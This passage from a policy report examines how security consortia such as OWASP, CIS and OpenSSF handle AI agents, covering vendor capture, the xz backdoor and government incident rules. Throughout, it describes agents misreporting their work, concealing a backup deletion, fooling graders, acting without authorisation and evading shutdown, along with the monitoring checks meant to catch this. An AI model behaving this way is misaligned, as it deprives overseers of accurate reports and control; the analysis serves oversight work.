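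SLSA and Scorecard have narrow purposes and can't be expected to cover everything. Hamer and colleagues' comparison, like CIS's model, was done on paper, and some of the matching relied on a language model, though they kept only matches that several methods agreed on. Still, a company that had adopted SLSA at its highest level would have been wrong to think it was protected against this software supply chain attack.

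All ten frameworks left out three useful tasks. The first was giving open-source projects money or paid staff, which might have made Collin less dependent on a stranger's help. The second was automatically scanning for unusual behaviour in each environment where software is built or run. Freund did roughly this by hand when he noticed a system behaving strangely and found out why. The third was arranging for organisations to help one another during an incident.

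Staged release also helped. Debian and other distributions try new versions on test systems before giving them to most users, so few important machines ran the backdoor. Like the one-day wait for npm packages, this worked without anyone judging Tan's character.

The comparison with agents is limited because someone planned and worked on the xz backdoor for more than two years, probably with colleagues, while the deceptive agents of 2026 acted within hours or days and mostly to complete a task. But the xz case shows a weakness in the reasonable-sounding practice of giving agents more access as they build up a good record, as Collin did with Tan. A deceptive contributor would also want to build a good record, and an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test could earn one without planning anything. So the person who extends an agent's access should also ask how much damage the agent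 could do if its record were misleading.

### What OpenSSF changed afterwards

OpenSSF responded publicly within three weeks. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) revealed that strangers had recently tried and failed to become maintainers of a popular JavaScript project by similar means. They listed warning signs, such as pressure from unknown people who vouch for one another, and advised projects to have a second developer review every change where possible, including maintainers' own. They acknowledged that their advice "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack", and considered proper support for maintainers the main deterrent.

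In February 2025 OpenSSF (2025) released the Open Source Project Security Baseline, a set of requirements in three levels. The lowest applies to any project, and the next assumes at least two maintainers. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSF Releases Security Baseline for Open Source Projects* describes it as a minimum for open-source software in general, so it wasn't specifically a response to xz, but parts of it would have been relevant. At the highest level, someone other than the author must approve each change, and projects need a policy of reviewing collaborators before giving them sensitive permissions. OpenSSF has kept revising the baseline, most recently in *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026). SLSA version 1.2, released in late 2025, also brought back source requirements, with two-party review at the top level.

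These are improvements on paper, and they address the right weakness. But projects adopt them voluntarily, and a lone maintainer still can't meet a rule that requires two people. OpenSSF also runs a badge scheme in which projects certify themselves. Its project pages, such as the one for *release-lab*, include a statement that no set of practices can guarantee software without vulnerabilities.

Detecting another attacker like Jia Tan from behaviour has proved harder. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), published seventeen months after Freund's discovery, reported no known attempts to search other projects automatically for similar conduct. Przymus and Durieux would like tools that track how a contributor's role changes over time, but they admit that Tan looked much like any keen and capable volunteer. Developers have a similar problem when they try to tell a deceptive model from an honest one by its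 ordinary work.

### Whether a misalignment requirement would spread

The documents and tools that spread had practical advantages. The Top 10 was short, and a powerful industry's rules referred to it. The CIS Controls gained legal weight. Scorecard needed no effort from the projects it scored, and signing became common among active projects once the registries built it in. But each project had to work out its own way to meet SLSA's harder requirements, and many got stuck.

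A rule that companies must compare an agent's reports with a log it can't edit fits in one sentence and would meet these criteria fairly well. Cloud providers already keep the logs, and the companies that make harnesses already handle the reports, so together they could supply the comparison as a standard feature. The incentives are also better, because a business that catches its own agent deleting backups saves its own files, whereas in open source volunteers do the extra work and large companies get most of the benefit.

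Probably few suppliers would run the false-list test, just as few adopted SLSA's isolated builds, because the test is laborious to set up and repeat. Large suppliers might run it if their customers insisted.

Legal incentives are the hardest to predict. Ohio's law gives companies a year to adjust when a framework they rely on changes, so a new control in the next version of the CIS Controls could reach companies in Ohio quickly. The same control in a companion guide might have no legal effect. A legal defence also makes a badly designed requirement more harmful. If CIS adopted the planted-report check and let companies write their own false reports, some would write very obvious ones, catch them all, and have a legal defence if an agent later told a subtler lie.

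The first consortium to set such a requirement should decide how to measure its results before publishing anything, because OWASP's record shows how hard results are to reconstruct twenty years later. It could ask members to volunteer, then randomly assign half of them to start the daily comparison in January and the rest in July. Outside auditors would check a sample of agents' reports from both groups during the first six months. If the early starters discovered false reports weeks sooner or lost fewer files, the consortium would have better evidence of its requirement's effect than OWASP has for the Top 10.

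## Vendor influence and widening scope in the consortia

The people who propose and draft a consortium's requirements often work for companies that sell security products, because few other employers have both the right experts and a reason to lend them. This arrangement produces useful guidance, but it risks vendor capture, in which a standard comes to serve the firms that write or fund it at the expense of the people it should protect.

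### How a company can shape a standard

Funding is the most obvious way for vendors to influence the consortia. Conference sponsors and corporate supporters provided about $2.35 million of OWASP's $4.59 million income in 2025. OWASP's board is elected, so this money probably buys more visibility than control. CoSAI's funders are more directly involved in its decisions, since employees of Google and Cisco chair its governing board. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) puts OpenSSF under the guidance of a governing board but opens the technical work to anyone, whether or not their employer is a member.

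Companies can also lend people to write the text, or donate a specification that already suits their own products. The Agent Control Standard was donated in 2026. A donation can save volunteers months of work, but they then start from the donor's view of the problem.

Other companies sell products based on the text without trying to change it. Contrast Security (2021) advertised a platform that "detects and prevents" the risks in OWASP's web list and produces compliance reports automatically. Such a company has a reason to care what the next edition contains, and it can also influence how customers understand the current one. Snyk, PointGuard AI and Promptfoo, which all sell security or testing tools, publish explanations of OWASP's entry on rogue agents. Customers who learn the list from a vendor get that vendor's interpretation, though nobody has shown that these three slanted their explanations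 to suit their tools.

No tool can adequately capture all ten risks on OWASP's web list, according to *OWASP Top 10 2017* (Johansson, 2018), a presentation with material from the list's lead author. Shortly before the presentation, OWASP had been through a dispute in which one person was linked to the list, a new category on it, and a product that addressed that category.

### The 2017 dispute over the OWASP Top 10

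In April 2017 OWASP published a draft of its next web Top 10 with two new categories. One covered poorly protected APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The other, "Insufficient Attack Protection", became known as A7, its position on the list, and covered applications that did not detect, block and respond to attacks. Unlike most of the list, A7 described a missing defence rather than a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

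Jeff Williams had written the first Top 10 and chaired OWASP for nine years, and he still led work on the list with Dave Wichers. He was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold software that sits inside an application and blocks attacks on it. Williams announced the draft in Contrast Security's *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10*. He dismissed web application firewalls, a competing kind of product, as ineffective and, in the same paragraph, recommended Contrast's product as a way to block attacks.

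Critics accused the project of favouring Contrast. juerkkil (2017), in *OWASP Top 10 2017 draft released*, wrote that Contrast had lobbied for A7 and pointed out that companies everywhere measured their security against the list, so a new category would create a large market. juerkkil also thought the category made no sense, because a static web page that runs no code gains nothing from a firewall, and adding one gives attackers another piece of software to attack. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* reported that accusations on Twitter extended to corruption and nepotism.

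The most telling objection came from Waratek, which asked OWASP to remove A7 and argued that "no vendor should provide leadership if it appears to benefit them". Waratek may also have disliked seeing a rival in charge of the list, but it sold the same kind of product as Contrast, so the category could have helped its own sales.

Williams's two roles and Contrast's marketing were public record, but the motive was an inference. Even if Contrast proposed A7, its staff may have sincerely believed that applications needed the protection, and presumably built a product to provide it for that reason.

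In *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams replied that anyone could submit data and comment on the draft, and that Contrast gained far more from older categories such as SQL injection. Williams also pointed to free tools that could do part of the job. Less convincingly, Williams cited the more than 20 vendors of such products as a sign that the problem was real. The number of vendors shows that investors expected customers, which was close to what worried the critics.

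Not everyone outside Contrast opposed the category. In *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts*, raesene (2017) noted that free firewalls existed and that nobody had dismissed two-factor login as a sales pitch for the token maker. raesene was torn over the lack of statistics, because automated scanners don't report when an application fails to block them. Deceptive agents pose a similar problem, since incident data can't include lies that nobody caught.

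The senior employee overseeing OWASP's projects defended the process, calling the draft the most open release so far (OWASP, 2017). The employee said they had seen no breach of project rules and asked anyone who had to submit the details. This response answered the complaint about procedure but not whether the rules should let someone lead a list that recommends what their company sells. OWASP's staff also had limited power over the content because, as TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update* explained, volunteer leaders ran their projects independently and made the major decisions themselves.

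In late May, Williams and Wichers handed the project to Andrew van der Stock, who brought in three co-leaders. At a summit in June, participants decided to ask OWASP's board to require at least two leaders from different firms for every flagship project. According to OWASP's summary of the meeting, the aim was to avoid vendor lock-in, "either real or perceived". In August the new team announced through OWASP that it would choose eight of the ten categories using data and the other two using a survey of practitioners. It also wanted developers to be able to deal with every category without paying for tools.

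Van der Stock's team reopened the call for data and received results from 23 contributors on more than 114,000 applications. More than 500 people answered the survey. The final list in November dropped both of the draft's new categories, as OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Release Notes* shows. It replaced them with insecure deserialisation (a flaw in how programs rebuild data they receive) and insufficient logging and monitoring.

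### Whether it was capture or a working correction

OWASP published a draft that included the category, people with no stake in Contrast objected, new leaders took over, and the category never reached the final list. The process corrected the draft without critics having to prove that the proposal was self-serving, which it may or may not have been.

But vendors kept their influence. Van der Stock worked at Synopsys, which supplied data along with Veracode, Checkmarx and other security companies. The process did improve, because several competitors now contributed where one had stood out before, and the team put the data and its analysis on GitHub, where anyone could rework them.

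The idea behind A7 also partly survived. In OWASP's (2017) announcement of the final list, van der Stock advised testers to ask an organisation whether it had noticed their activity and would have responded without prompting. That is close to what A7 required of applications. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people considered insufficient logging a missing control, which was also a common complaint about A7. Companies buy logging and monitoring products too, so a category can help vendors and still be worth having. Hundreds of practitioners helped choose this one.

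Van der Stock gave a good reason to keep some room for judgement. In 2007, without any supporting data, he added cross-site request forgery to the Top 10. This attack makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. He estimated that nearly every application had the flaw then and fewer than 5% had it ten years later, mainly because modern frameworks prevent it by default. The Top 10 may be only partly responsible for the drop. Still, a list limited to well-documented risks would have left the flaw out, and would leave out deceptive agents today.

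The 2017 correction may be hard to repeat for agents. People noticed the vendor's influence because the Top 10 was OWASP's most downloaded document and Contrast had named its own product beside the new category. A specialised guide to agents has far fewer readers. Van der Stock called the rule about unrelated leaders "an incredible win" for the Top 10 but could only hope other flagship projects would consider it.

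Critics are also much better at spotting a suspicious addition than an omission. Waratek could object to A7 because it was in the text. If a guide to agents does not cover false reports, no competitor gains an unfair advantage, so companies that might have objected have less reason to look for the gap.

### The CIS guides and their co-authors

CIS wrote its guide to agents with Astrix Security and Cequence Security, two companies that sell security for agents. The three also wrote guides to language models and to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. CIS (2026) announced the guides on 20 April under all three organisations' names, so the vendors' involvement was disclosed, unlike Contrast's, which critics had to uncover.

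According to the announcement, Astrix contributed its expertise in securing agents and "non-human identities", meaning the keys, tokens and accounts that let software log in to other software. Cequence contributed its experience with applications and APIs, and shaped the advice on seeing and controlling what AI systems can reach. Both subjects are prominent in the agent guide.

The companies' involvement doesn't by itself show that they steered the guide towards their products. The guide adapts the CIS Controls, which already covered accounts, access and logs. CIS would probably have included these subjects with different partners, though perhaps in less detail. The co-authors more plausibly influenced what the guide leaves out. Nobody in the announcement claims expertise in model behaviour, and the guide's main requirements don't include comparing an agent's report with the trace of its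 actions.

Curtis Dukes, the CIS executive in charge of security best practices, described the guides as a "shared effort to bring clarity" where organisations were looking for direction. That is a fair defence of working with specialists, but it would be stronger if CIS also listed the subjects it considered and left out, with its reasons. Readers could then tell whether CIS had rejected a check on false reports or never discussed one.

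### Who runs the Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, so its influence was plain at the start. The Cloud Security Alliance said the new alliance had neither a charter nor a board. It had an interest in pointing this out, because it competes with the alliance for members and publishes its own guidance on agents. But people outside that rivalry had similar concerns. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed a consortium, and welcomed the move to the Linux Foundation on 2 September.

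The Linux Foundation, one of the Open Secure AI Alliance's first partners, now provides neutral governance across vendors, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review. Making the Alliance a Linux Foundation project answers the objection that a single company owned it, but doesn't show who settles disagreements or approves a final text. In early September, the Alliance's website listed it as a Linux Foundation project and invited companies to enrol, but the main page named no board and linked to no charter. The Alliance may have had both by then or adopted them since. A company deciding whether to follow its recommendations should ask who sits on the board and request a copy of the charter.

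SiliconANGLE counted roughly two dozen founding members at the launch and more than 120 members one week later. They include Visa, Capital One and BlackRock, which mainly buy security products and would suffer if their own agents lost data or misreported payments. Such companies have more reason than a vendor to want a requirement that gives nobody a product to sell, but their staff would have to take part in the drafting for this to influence the standard.

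OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the Alliance by August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the company's decision to concern that people could turn open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, into weapons, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. All three companies helped found CoSAI, so their absence doesn't mean they avoid security consortia in general.

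Both sides of the argument over open models have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run models themselves, and Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps closed. The Alliance argues on its website that defenders need systems they can inspect, and that widely available models extend competition to "chips, applications, and services". The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) states the Alliance's position in its title. These commercial interests make it harder for the Alliance to write a requirement that all the main developers would accept, though they don't make either position wrong.

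Openness also helps less with deception than readers might infer from the Alliance's arguments. A company that downloads a model can't read the model's aims from its weights, though it can run as many tests as it likes and record everything the model writes, which is more than a customer of a closed model can do. If ordinary training rewarded the model for hiding failures, every company that downloads it gets the same problem.

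### OWASP's growth and its budget

Vendors gain influence partly because consortia take on more work than they can pay for. Scope creep, in which a consortium takes on subjects beyond its original purpose, expertise or resources, can therefore lead to vendor capture.

OWASP began with web applications. It now has about 275 projects. Besides its web Top 10, it publishes separate lists for language models and agents, a catalogue of threats to agents, and a severity score for flaws in AI systems. In February 2023 its board voted 6–0 to change the W in its name from "Web" to "Worldwide". Mark Curphey, who proposed the change, had also signed an open letter saying that OWASP was failing to support the projects it already had. The board discussed the letter at the same meeting.

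The letter made five requests, which appear in OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023):

- a public plan that sets priorities among projects and says how OWASP will fund them
- a governance structure that gives companies, governments and major sponsors more access
- enough money to sustain and improve the main projects
- better infrastructure, so that volunteers can concentrate on their projects
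- active management of projects and local chapters

The signatories thought the projects alone would need $5 million to $10 million a year for developers and other staff. That is more than OWASP's entire income in 2025, which also had to cover its conferences.

The governance request shows how hard it is to get money without giving up independence. The signatories wanted to give sponsors and "key technology providers" more access, partly to attract funding, but Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?* (2023) summarised the same request as emphasising vendor independence. A consortium can try to do both, for example by capping the number of seats sponsors hold, but a sponsor that pays for a role in governance will expect some influence.

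ZAP, a free tool that tests web applications for flaws, left OWASP after the funding didn't come. Hundreds of thousands of companies and individuals used it, but most of its small core team worked on it in their own time, as the team explained when asking users how to fund it (ZAP, 2023). Everyone on the core team had signed the open letter. ZAP joined the Software Security Project around the beginning of September 2023. The move increased the number of people working on ZAP full time from one to two (ZAP, 2023).

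By March 2024 the Linux Foundation had withdrawn its support, which left the tool in what ZAP (2024) called "a very precarious position". The company Crash Override then agreed to fund two people for 80% of their time over two years. Checkmarx, which sells application security testing, later hired three members of the core team. The tool is now called "ZAP by Checkmarx", though ZAP says its core team still controls it.

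A vendor can therefore rescue a project without taking it over. But it is hard to know how independent ZAP's team would be if the tool began to take customers from Checkmarx. No one has reported such a conflict, and the earlier sponsor left the project's governance unchanged.

To test agents for deception, OWASP would need a large set of simulated tasks. Specialists take many months to build such a set, as Chen and colleagues found, and someone would have to keep replacing the tasks. OWASP is unlikely to manage this with volunteers, since it has already lost one of its most popular tools for lack of funding. If an AI developer offered to pay, OWASP would be taking money from a company whose models it was going to test.

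A requirement to compare agents' reports with independent logs would be a much smaller expansion of scope. It would extend OWASP's threat model but require little new expertise or money, because security practitioners already know how to compare records and the companies that follow the requirement would do most of the work.

### What OpenSSF does with AI

OpenSSF has more generous backers than OWASP. It and Alpha-Omega, another Linux Foundation fund, manage $12.5 million in grants from March 2026, more than two and a half times OWASP's income for the previous year.

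The grants were for securing open-source software, and much of OpenSSF's recent AI work has the same purpose. Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) reports that in May OpenSSF took in OSS-CRS, a project on systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. Alpha-Omega provided the initial funding for Akrites, a separate initiative to protect important open-source software as AI makes flaws easier to find. In the Linux Foundation announcement, Matt Wilson of Amazon Web Services said that maintainers deserved a coordinated partnership rather than "a flood of reports".

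OpenSSF exists to protect open-source software, and AI has changed both the threats and the tools, so its AI work is not obviously scope creep. Its Secure Agentic Framework goes further because it is meant to become a standard for agents themselves. The Linux Foundation now hosts both that framework and the Open Secure AI Alliance, so two of its projects could give companies different advice about the same agent.

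Vendors also contribute to OpenSSF in smaller ways. In March the security company Kusari made its supply-chain tool free for OpenSSF projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026). Maintainers save money, and Kusari gains users who may recommend the tool to their employers. This exchange is fairly harmless as long as OpenSSF's requirements don't depend on the tool.

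Three of OpenSSF's largest recent donors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the models inside many agents. If OpenSSF's framework required developers to publish how often their models file false reports, it would burden and possibly embarrass these donors. There is no evidence that any of them has discouraged such a requirement. But staff who depend on the next grant might hesitate to propose one, and outsiders would see only that the framework didn't include it.

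### Whether vendors favour what they can sell

The consortia's texts on agents give more detail on identity, permissions and monitoring than on how models behave, as would be expected if vendors shaped the guidance to suit their products. The CIS guide sets out limits on access but no test of whether an agent reports honestly. OWASP names deceptive behaviour, but its advice on restricting and recording an agent's actions is much easier to follow than its advice on detecting deception.

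The Open Secure AI Alliance shows the same pattern. Its website includes "alignment mechanisms" among the things that should be open and testable, but none of the seven layers in its description of an agent is about alignment. The tools that members contributed, according to SiliconANGLE and Virtualization & Cloud Review, mostly deal with access too:

| Contributor | Contribution | Main subject |
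|---|---|---|
| Okta | Ways of giving agents an identity | Identity |
| HPE | Work on verifying the identity of running software | Identity |
| Amazon | Cedar, a language for access rules | Permissions |
| Red Hat | asago, which connects written policy to controls on running systems | Permissions |
| Uber | ADR, which detects and responds to problems with agents | Monitoring |
| Microsoft | PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems | Testing, which can include model behaviour |

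This probably gives some support to the sceptical view of vendors. Okta sells identity services, so it naturally contributed code for identity. But even a consortium with no vendors would probably write more about permissions than about model behaviour, because people understand permissions much better and can test them more easily.

Organisations with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions. UK AISI responded to its July incident with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. The SAFE draft suggests blocking outbound connections by default, restricting agents to approved targets and stopping them automatically when it is unclear what they may do. Vendors helped write that draft, but those measures also match the failures in the 2026 incidents. Uber, which mainly uses security tools, also contributed one for monitoring.

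The two explanations lead to different predictions about measures that are well understood but hard to sell. One such measure is letting an agent stop and report that it cannot meet its target, without treating the report as a failure. Another is comparing the agent's daily summary with a log the company already keeps. An ordinary auditor could check both, and neither needs an expensive product. If the consortia chose controls only because they were easy to understand and test, both would be good candidates, but the CIS guide's main requirements include neither.

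That fits the commercial explanation slightly better, but the evidence is thin. The omission may be an oversight, since security teams are used to asking whether an action was authorised and have less practice asking whether the software described it truthfully. Vendors could also start selling tools that compare agents' reports with logs, and several might then push for the standards to require this. At least one start-up already sells tools for detecting misalignment in companies' agents. Commercial interest could get misalignment into the standards faster than volunteers would, though a consortium would have to make sure companies could also meet the requirement with a free tool.

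The reason the guidance concentrates on permissions makes little difference to the missing backups. A rule that blocked the deletion would have saved the files even if an identity vendor had written it to sell more licences. The vendor's influence would matter the next morning, when the agent reported that it had compressed old archives and the company had bought no tool to check that report.

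## The case for dividing the work with governments, developers and evaluators

A company can check its agent's reports against a log, but it can't find out why the agent files false ones or retrain the model to stop it. The developer is much better placed to do both, and a government can require the developer to reveal what it found. Some people therefore take a third position, that consortia should write the rules for deploying agents, such as which files an agent may delete and who checks its reports. Developers, outside evaluators and governments should write the rules for how the models behave.

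### The argument for a division

The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, states the idea most clearly in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The paper separates an agent into the model, the guardrails around it, the harness and the tools. The model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while sandboxes and tool permissions suit conventional controls that work the same way every time. Developers, deployers and users each control different layers, so the Forum wants guidance for each group to cover "the layers over which they have direct control and responsibility".

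Dividing the work makes sense because a rule is useful only if the organization it applies to can follow it. OWASP recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks, but a company that rents access to a model can't do that. A division would also spare consortia the work of building and constantly replacing tests for deception.

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face break-in, its models behaved far better with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. A developer's test result may therefore not hold when a customer uses the same model in a different harness.

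The main risk of dividing the work is that each side assumes the other has covered deception. Something like this happened when the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for proving identity online, answered a NIST request for comments on agent security. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by volunteers, warns that agents may pursue objectives "misaligned with user intent" even when nobody manipulates them, and it mentions research on scheming. For controls on the model itself, it defers to an existing NIST publication. But that publication classifies attacks on AI systems, so it is the wrong source of controls for a model that deceives people unprompted.

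The volunteers' other advice would still help. They want every agent to have its own identity and credentials that expire within minutes. In the case of the missing backups, the log would then show that the agent had deleted the files, and nobody would waste time questioning the employee whose password it had used.

The Frontier Model Forum has a similar gap. It calls "misaligned agent actions" the chief challenge, but it uses the term to include actions caused by prompt injection. All three attack vectors it describes require an attacker, and it says only that the same measures "may also be relevant" to accidental harm. It does list benchmarks for agents' reliability without hostile inputs as an open problem. Still, dividing the work would mean relying on the Forum's member companies for rules about model behaviour, and their brief is mostly about attacks.

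Nobody has settled where one side's job ends. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents, including harm from unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.)

### What American agencies ask for

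NIST's request for comments, published in January 2026, covered hostile data and models with planted flaws, but also the possibility that a model could take harmful actions without any adversarial input, for example by gaming its instructions or pursuing misaligned objectives. The request was still about security, however. The deletion of the backups would count as a security problem in every version of the story, because the company lost access to its data. The false summary would count only if someone treated a misleading report as damage to the integrity of the company's records.

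NIST followed this in February with its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The security research could include deception, but none of the three areas is specifically about it.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from the US standards agency NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is much more direct about incidents during training and testing. The agencies use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and that breaks its operator's rules or safeguards, stated or unstated, on what the task includes or how people supervise the agent. If an attacker told the agent what to do, through prompt injection or a planted backdoor, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't count it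 as the primary cause of a control incident.

This definition distinguishes between the versions of the missing-backups incident better than OWASP's definitions do. The planted version is an ordinary cyberattack. The misread version is probably a control incident, because the agent broke an implicit policy against deleting backups. The concealed version is a clearer case, because the false summary also undermined human oversight. Since the definition doesn't require an incident to affect anyone outside the company, it covers a case that the mandatory part of SAFE appears to miss.

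Several of the measures match what went wrong in July. The agencies recommend:

- using each test environment only once and restricting agents' communication with one another
- sending any network access through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible
- assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up
- giving outsiders a way to report incidents

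OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board, and AISI's later agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Hugging Face, an outsider, was the first to notice the break-in at its systems.

The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. The company with the missing backups could use the definition but is not required to.

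A shared definition could also make incident records more useful. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that collected reports would give standards bodies evidence about which precautions work. Hoefer also warns that candid reports would carry the same legal risk as SAFE's.

### Standards that the developers set for themselves

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has less detail but involves the developers directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

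| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Because the minimum standards each company has promised are "internal", they could differ from those of the other five. One company might measure how often its models misreport their work, while another might focus on the theft of model weights. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

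It isn't clear who would judge the auditors either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers this a giant loophole in the accord. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from closing the loophole, but the objection is sound because approvals from auditors who apply different tests mean different things.

The accord may become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving it legal force. But at the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

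### Laws written for catastrophes

California and the European Union already have binding rules for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Unusually, these incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.

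That rule applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to alter records to fool automated graders during a test of hacking rather than deception, so the first condition may well hold. The second is debatable, and LawAI thinks basic incident reporting should avoid contested conditions like this.

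The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers misalignment more broadly. Loss of control is one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess under the code's safety and security chapter. The code lists misalignment with human intent, deception and resistance to having goals changed among its causes. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Signatories must also generally use independent evaluators, unless, for example, they can't find qualified ones. But each developer proposes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so the code sets no common minimum standard for honesty.

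An agent that hides the deletion of one company's backups causes far less harm than California's rules are meant to address. Under the EU code, it would matter mainly as a sign of a larger problem with the model. The consortia write most of their requirements about intruders. Everyday deception of a business can therefore be left out of both government rules and consortium standards, even if everyone does the job they agreed to do. People who favour dividing the work need to assign that case to someone explicitly.

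### Security agencies that already cover behaviour

Two official security bodies appear to take misalignment seriously. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote guidance on agents with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including the NSA, which lists it as *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, dated 30 April 2026.

The agencies devote a section to "behaviour risks" and put attacks under a separate heading. In one example, an agent that is supposed to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal vulnerabilities they have found. This is clearer than either of OWASP's definitions of T7, but the section still opens with a longer scenario about an attack, in which a malicious employee tricks an agent into deleting firewall logs.

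The recommendations include both of the inexpensive measures that the CIS guide's main requirements lack. Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Operators should use several independent monitoring systems that "cross-validate agent reports and system logs", and agents should not be able to write to those logs. The required human approval for deleting critical records could have saved the missing backups, and so could the cross-check if it had run soon enough.

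This gives some support to the suspicion that vendors influence what consortia leave out, since agencies with nothing to sell thought of both measures. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which few companies selling agents would suggest. But the cross-check is one line among dozens, and the agencies don't specify how often to run it or how many false reports it should catch, so an auditor would have the same trouble with it as with OWASP's advice.

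The agencies also divide their advice by reader, with a section on design for developers and sections on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. They suggest that each group consult the other sections when buying or building. But they put all the advice in one document and argue that AI security belongs within existing cybersecurity frameworks. This is better than having separate bodies write separate rules, because an operator can see what the developer was supposed to do.

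The agencies' guidance explains misalignment clearly, but for threat modelling it refers operators to taxonomies such as OWASP's. An operator who follows that reference could end up with a definition of rogue agents that covers only "malicious or compromised" ones.

In its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework also has separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in important sectors and the general public. In the second version, a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

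TC260 shows that a cybersecurity committee can treat misalignment as part of its own work. Its framework is only guidance, and a warning about AI seizing control does little to help an office manager whose agent has misreported a deletion. But TC260 also writes China's national cybersecurity standards, so it could turn this guidance into testable requirements more easily than a volunteer project could.

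### What OpenAI discloses

Developers have the best evidence of how models misbehave, and at least one has begun to publish it regularly. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September 2026, describes a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. Examples of what OpenAI would report include models finding new ways to act without authorisation or coordinate with other models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

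OpenAI published six reports with the framework, covering the previous six months. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that concealed errors from the people overseeing them, invented data, and put files online that nobody had authorised them to share. All six cases emerged while the systems were still in development.

These cases are closer to the concealed deletion than most of what SAFE would collect. A case is relevant if it involves hiding a mistake, even if there is no outside victim. A consortium could use them to write realistic tasks for its false-list test.

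The reports have two limitations for a company choosing an agent. OpenAI decides what to investigate and publish, so six reports in six months may reflect those choices more than the models' behaviour. And the company can't tell from one striking case how often the released model does the same thing. It would need to know the rate, and the harness and permissions OpenAI used to measure it.

### Who can veto or redact an evaluator's findings

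Outside evaluators could check what developers choose to report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited publishing rights.

In November OpenAI made a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Both companies therefore control some of what the public sees but have given up the power to block a report outright.

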